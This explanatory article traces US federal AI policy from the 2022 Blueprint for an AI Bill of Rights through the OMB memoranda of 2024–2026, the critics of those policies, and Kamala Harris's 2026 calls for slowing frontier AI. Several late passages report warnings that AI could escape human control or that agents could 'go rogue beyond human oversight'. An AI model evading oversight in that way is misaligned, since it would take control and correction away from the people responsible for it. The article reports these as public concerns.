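Harris presented the policy to reporters on 28 March as "three new binding requirements". According to the White House's *Press Call by Vice President Harris on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), these were safeguards for rights and safety, a yearly public list of each agency's AI systems and their risks, and a chief AI officer at every agency. As an example, she said that a veterans' hospital that wants to use AI to help diagnose patients would first have to show that the AI does not produce racially biased diagnoses. Her example summarizes the discrimination rules fairly, although she did not mention the waivers.

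The other well-known example, facial recognition at airports, comes from the accompanying White House fact sheet, *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024), and does not appear in the transcript of her remarks. The fact sheet promised that travellers would "continue" to be able to opt out of face scans without delay or losing their place in line. The word "continue" suggests the policy would protect an existing option rather than create one.

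The fact sheet also credits the Blueprint, but Harris did not name it on the call. She said that computer scientists, civil rights leaders, legal scholars and business leaders had helped shape the new requirements. She had listed the same four groups five months earlier when describing how the Blueprint came about.

Alondra Nelson, who had since moved to the Center for American Progress, was more explicit, saying in *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI* that the administration had "turned that blueprint into a foundation". This was accurate for the government's own use of AI, since agencies now had a deadline and had to justify exceptions. But a later OMB director could withdraw the memorandum.

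### Revocation and replacement

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which orders officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). He also directed OMB to revise M-24-10, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

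The revocation also removed the order's basis for collecting safety-test results from AI developers. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, August 2026) described a new federal process for advanced AI, many details of which were confidential.

OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, four months after the older memo's main deadline. It issued a replacement partly because the 2020 law still required a policy. In its announcement, the White House (2025) quoted the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption of AI.

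*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI. Russell Vought, OMB's new director, gave agencies a year to document that they followed seven practices. The table compares these practices and related provisions with the 15 practices in M-24-10, the last six of which applied only to rights-impacting AI.

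| M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|
| Complete an impact assessment | Still required, with a cost analysis and a signature from the official who accepts the risk |
| Test performance in a real-world context | Still required before deployment, in less detail |
| Get an independent evaluation | Now part of the impact assessment |
| Monitor the AI in use | Still required |
| Review risks at least once a year | Periodic human review, where feasible |
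| Reduce new risks, or stop using the AI | Still required |
| Train the people who operate it | Still required |
| Provide human oversight | Still required |
| Give public notice in plain language | No separate practice; agencies still publish inventories of their AI |
| Test for disparities between groups and reduce discrimination | No separate practice; the impact assessment covers civil rights and plans to reduce harms |
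| Consult affected communities | An option for users and the public to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Monitor specifically for discrimination | General monitoring includes possible violations of civil rights law |
| Notify people who receive an adverse decision | No equivalent |
| Offer human review and a remedy | Still required, when appropriate |
| Let people opt out | No equivalent, except in pilot projects where possible |

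M-25-21 kept much of what the Blueprint recommends for safe and effective systems, along with the chance to appeal to a human. It cut the most from protections against discrimination and requirements for notice. An agency could meet the memo's requirements for a hiring tool without comparing results for men and women. If the agency did find an unjustified gap that was still legal, it would no longer have to reduce that gap.

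Dropping the notice requirement also weakens the appeal process. When an agency cuts a woman's benefits, she will usually know it, but the agency's AI policy no longer requires anyone to tell her that software was involved, so she could end up like the Medicaid client in the Blueprint.

OMB raised the threshold for its presumption in 2025. Its 2024 list of presumed uses covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed decision, while the 2025 presumption applied only where the AI was a principal basis for the decision. Both memoranda used "principal basis" in their main definitions, but in 2024 an agency whose software only significantly influenced hiring had to document its case for an exemption. Under M-25-21, it could argue that the presumption never applied. Overturning the presumption also became easier, since the chief AI officer no longer had to do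 it personally or report it to OMB within 30 days. The grounds for waivers did not change.

Young had recommended the Blueprint as a source of further practices. In the corresponding passage, Vought pointed instead to Executive Order 14179 and to an order on trustworthy AI that Trump had signed in 2020. Because the 2020 order predates the Blueprint, practices that survived into 2025 do not prove that the Blueprint was still shaping policy.

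### The rules in 2026

OMB added rules for buying large language models in a later memorandum, M-26-04. According to *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, a blog post by Fiddler AI, which sells AI monitoring software, contracts must require models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and agencies can terminate a contract if the supplier doesn't comply. Lander, Nelson and the ACLU had all wanted the government to use its buying power to influence AI companies, but their aim was to prevent discrimination and protect rights. The "Unbiased AI Principles" in M-26-04 are about truthfulness and political slant.

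The deadline for M-25-21's seven practices was 3 April 2026. Reporters at the news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had stopped four others. The colonoscopy and breast exam tools are similar to the diagnostic tools in Harris's example, but the department no longer had to show specifically that they were free of racial bias.

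Other agencies reclassified some of their AI uses. The Energy Department, for example, relabeled two deployed Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs airport screening and whose agents use a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify, had not published an update. Still, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the Trump administration had kept "a significant number" of the Biden-era practices. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also found similar elements in the two memoranda but described the newer one as more flexible and led by agencies.

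In hiring, much depended on the threshold for high-impact AI. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised agencies that using AI to evaluate applicants was generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the AI's work.

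The invented hiring tool would probably still be high-impact on this reading, because nobody reads the applications it rejects. The required practices would generally not apply if the software instead summarised every application and recommended whom to interview, and a recruiter reviewed and adopted its recommendations. That is reasonable if the recruiter forms an independent view. But OSTP had warned about automation bias, and without testing the agency might not notice that the recommendations favoured men. Anex-Ries similarly objected that such a tool could have "a pretty big bearing" on who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards.

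## Objections from industry and from people focused on catastrophic risk

The 2025 changes gave business groups and Republicans much of what they had wanted since OSTP published the Blueprint. Their complaints were quite different, and some are better supported than others by what OSTP and Biden wrote.

### Business groups and Republicans

In October 2022, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, called the Blueprint "an insult to both AI and the Bill of Rights". He argued that laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance already apply whether or not a computer is involved, so Americans did not need separate guidelines for algorithms.

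Harris agreed with part of this. Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* quoted her in May 2023 as saying that "every company must comply with existing laws". Whether those laws are enough depends on the sector. Lenders already have to explain why they refuse someone credit, so the Blueprint's principle on notice and explanation adds fairly little there. But no general federal law requires employers to tell applicants that software scored them, so a woman whom the hiring tool rejects may have a good discrimination claim and never learn of it.

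Trump's officials have since made a version of Castro's argument abroad. The trade publication Forkast reported that all 20 members of the G20 endorsed a set of AI principles on 1–2 September 2026. The principles advise against new regulators just for AI and favour existing sector rules. Michael Kratsios, who now runs OSTP, was one of the hosts. The Blueprint is compatible with most of the principles, since OSTP never asked for a new regulator and took many of its examples of good practice from sector-specific laws.

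Two House committee chairmen, Frank Lucas and James Comer, raised a narrower objection in a January 2023 letter to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar. They wrote that the Blueprint sent conflicting messages about federal policy because Congress had already assigned NIST to write a framework for AI risk.

The two documents do differ in that NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, while OSTP set expectations that apply regardless of that tolerance. An employer following NIST could decide that a small gap between men and women was acceptable without writing the justification that OSTP wanted. But an employer can write the justification and still follow NIST, so OSTP's expectation adds work more than it contradicts NIST. Biden's order later drew on both documents with little difficulty.

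A company would have had difficulty telling whether the Blueprint covered it, because OSTP did not define the word "meaningfully" in its test for coverage. That vagueness matters less in guidance than in a statute, but a legislature that copied the wording into law would have to define the word first.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, warned in October 2022 that some of the Blueprint's recommendations could hold American companies back against foreign competitors if policymakers adopted them. The concern about cost is reasonable, particularly for small firms. If an independent evaluation of a hiring tool costs $50,000, a company with 100,000 applicants pays 50 cents per application, while one with 1,000 pays $50. OSTP said that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, but it gave no cheaper option for a small employer whose software makes the same decisions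 as a large employer's.

Trade groups made similar claims about Executive Order 14110, with less support from the text. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, called the order an "AI red tape wishlist" that would keep new companies out of the market. The Chamber saw promise in the order but said regulators shouldn't treat it as "a blank check". The order's main requirement for private developers was to report on very large models, and the general threshold was above the estimated computing power used to train any model then on the market, so a start-up building a hiring tool would have had nothing to report. Szabo's warning makes more sense as a prediction about how agencies would use the studies and guidance Biden had ordered.

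By 2024 the objection had become ideological. The Republican platform that July promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The platform didn't list those ideas, and much of the order is hard to describe that way, including the reports on models that might help someone build a biological weapon. The most likely target is the parts on discrimination.

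People disagree about what counts as discrimination. Some think an employer discriminates only by treating people differently because of a trait such as sex. Others think an employer can also discriminate by using a neutral-looking test that screens out far more women without a good business reason, which lawyers call disparate impact. OSTP's definition covers both. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, long before Biden took office. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority.

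Critics of disparate impact can also point out that correcting for it means paying attention to race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. An employer who discards the hiring tool's rankings after seeing that few women passed might face a similar claim. The court allowed more room for changes to a test before anyone takes it, which supports OSTP's advice to look for disparities before launch.

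The NIST framework, which Lucas and Comer had wanted to protect from the Blueprint, faced the ideological objection too two and a half years later. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from the framework.

Some of the hostility was about Harris herself. In May 2023, TheBlaze used the headline of *Kamala Harris tasked with cracking down on AI* to attack her record on border security, which has no bearing on whether the Blueprint was good policy.

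### Civil liberties groups

Civil liberties groups complained that the Blueprint did too little. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns against police surveillance, said in October 2022 that "we don't need a blueprint, we need bans". He thought the White House had done far too little about everyday uses of AI, particularly by the police.

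Cahn's criticism is compatible with the Chamber's complaint, because the Chamber was worried about how legislators might later use the principles, while Cahn was judging their immediate effect, and they had no legal force when they were published. OMB's 2024 memorandum addressed part of Cahn's complaint, but not for city police, who make many of the arrests that people worry about.

Cahn's demand also goes further than the ACLU's 2023 request that Harris make the five principles binding. Testing and human review can reduce arrests caused by false matches, but they don't address the objection to police being able to identify every face at a protest, and more accurate software makes that problem worse. OSTP wrote that surveillance should not limit people's rights or opportunities, but its exemptions for police weaken that protection.

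### Dangers that rules about decisions miss

Few people known for their work on catastrophic risk seem to have responded directly to the Blueprint. It came out before ChatGPT, when far fewer officials were paying attention to them, and it wasn't about catastrophic risk. Their case against relying on it has to be inferred mostly from what they have said about AI in general.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it less than four weeks after meeting Harris at the White House. Because of how they work, none of the Blueprint's principles would do much to reduce that risk.

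Most of the Blueprint assumes that a system makes or influences a decision affecting a particular person, who can then find out about it and object. A model that gives a user working instructions for making a dangerous virus does not fit this assumption, because it has not decided anything about anyone. The people who might die have no notice to receive and no decision to appeal, and the user, the only person dealing with the system, is satisfied with it. A disparity assessment would find no problem if the model helped men and women equally well.

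The danger may also come before there is a product to assess. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a public warning reproduced in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026), he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". If he is right, a company could lose control of a model it was using only to build the next one, in which case OSTP's instruction to test a system before deploying it to the public would come too late.

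Defenders of the Blueprint can reply that OSTP wrote it for hospitals, landlords and employers, and that a rule about tenant screening can be good even if it does nothing to prevent a pandemic. The administration also addressed catastrophic risks separately. In the week of the London speech, Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute to test models for dangerous capabilities.

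That answer was good in November 2023 but is weaker now that Trump has revoked the order. In June 2025 the administration also turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. The center still tests models for some of the same dangers.

### The dispute over "existential"

In London, Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. People who work on catastrophic risk have a technical reason to resist that use of the word. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the term "existential risk," made permanence part of its definition in 2002, so it depends on whether humanity could recover as well as on how many people die.

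Governments usually make technology safer by trial and error. Hospitals adopted the sepsis model, researchers found that it raised too many false alarms, and hospitals could then fix it or switch it off. Much of the Blueprint works this way, through monitoring, appeals and a human who can step in. This is sensible when mistakes are survivable. Society can survive most mistakes with benefits software, though the patient does not always. Trial and error fails for an accident that nobody survives. If "existential" covers both kinds of mistake, officials no longer have a short term for the ones they must prevent the first time.

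In her November 2023 speech in London, Harris called the existential threats from AI "profound." She also gave the example of a senior who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and she had some reason to worry that such harms would get no attention if she didn't raise them.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about harms such as bias or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is evidence against the fear that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from present harms. It is weaker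 evidence about a government office with a fixed budget, where money for one kind of test may well come out of the money for another.

The British and American AI safety institutes have since moved away from Harris's broad definition of "AI safety". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Biden's institute was also supposed to work on discrimination, but its successor's priorities are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI systems. Some critics had feared that a broad definition would crowd out work on catastrophic risk, but the institutes have instead shifted away from bias and discrimination.

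### Harris in September 2026

Within a day of Coxon's resignation, at least 22 elected officials, all but three of them Democrats, had responded by calling for legislation, according to a count that Beeton cites. That weekend Amodei called for a slowdown. Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He soon began calling the warnings a hoax.

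Harris had joined calls to slow AI development by 14 September. *Kamala Harris, Yapay Zeka Gelişimini Yavaşlatma Çağrısı Yaptı* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish news report, describes a post on X in which she wrote that AI was advancing at an alarming speed. She said that industry leaders now supported the responsible slowdown that the public and many researchers already wanted. She praised AI's progress in medicine, but warned that without sensible protections AI could escape human control entirely.

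Kalaycı also reported that Harris had asked Congress to create a federal oversight agency and Trump to pursue an international treaty. American coverage of her trip to Seoul a month later repeated both ideas. News Radio 920's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026) credited them to the technology site The Next Web. It described a federal body that would oversee AI development and testing, and a treaty that would include China and cover dangerous uses and the speed of development. Harris had therefore made the proposals by September, before her trip to Seoul.

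Representative Ro Khanna, also a Democrat, had called for such an agency before she did. Within a day of Coxon's post, he asked for one like those for nuclear power and aviation. The proposal conflicts with the G20 principles, but the argument that existing regulators are enough is weakest here. The EEOC can act against an employer whose software discriminates, and a bank regulator can do the same with a lender, but neither is responsible for deciding whether a company should train a more powerful model.

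### The Seoul speech

Harris spoke at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul on 14 October. Her text of the speech, *American Leadership and the Future of Alliances* (Harris, 2026), compares the "existential risk" from AI with that from nuclear weapons in scale and complexity. She listed three dangers "by the industry's own admission": biological weapons that could kill millions, cyberattacks that could paralyse financial, energy and health systems, and agents that go rogue beyond human oversight. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026), describes the first danger more broadly as "AI-enabled weapons".

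Harris had named two of the three dangers in her London speech. The third, loss of control, was new, and it was the one that people focused on catastrophic risk had most reason to want included in 2023. The list left out the personal harms she had described in London, and she now used "existential" in much the same way as the people she had challenged there.

To address these dangers, she wanted the US government to require independent monitoring and testing, transparency, and "an emergency safety shut-off". She also wanted to bring China into talks on slowing AI development and setting common testing standards. The Straits Times quotes her as saying that there is room for cooperation "where our interests are aligned", despite the two countries' wider rivalry.

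The evidence that Harris changed her mind about discrimination is thin. She named neither the Blueprint nor discrimination when she set out the dangers and the safeguards, and the Reuters account mentions neither. But she did say that guardrails should ensure that "privacy is paramount; and equal access to opportunity is guaranteed". Her point about privacy is close to the Blueprint's third principle, and equal opportunity is close to its concern with access to jobs, housing and education. The omissions may also reflect the occasion, since she was speaking about alliances to a foreign policy institute, and the United States can fix its own benefits software without a treaty with China.

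She also briefly described her record on AI, including the trip to London, an agreement among 30 countries on military AI, and the companies' voluntary commitments, which she said had become the basis of safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. As in 2023, she called the commitments a starting point. She did not include the Blueprint, which she had told the London audience she and Biden "created".

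Another Democrat, Michigan Senate nominee Abdul El-Sayed, addressed both kinds of harm that autumn. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) reports that he called AI an existential risk and wanted to halt frontier research. He also wanted to ban companies from using AI to deny medical care or to make hiring and firing decisions. His proposed ban is stricter than the Blueprint, under which an employer could keep a hiring tool if it passed its tests and applicants could reach a human.

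Harris's position on speed has changed more clearly than her position on discrimination. In July 2023 she warned against slowing down innovation that could improve people's lives. In Seoul she said she had called for "a slowdown of frontier AI development" so that governments could put guardrails in place. She still rejected the idea of having to choose between winning the AI race and keeping AI safe, according to News Radio 920. The two positions are compatible if a government slows only the training of the most powerful models and does not restrict useful products. However, some of those products, including the medical ones she praised in September, may depend on the more powerful models.
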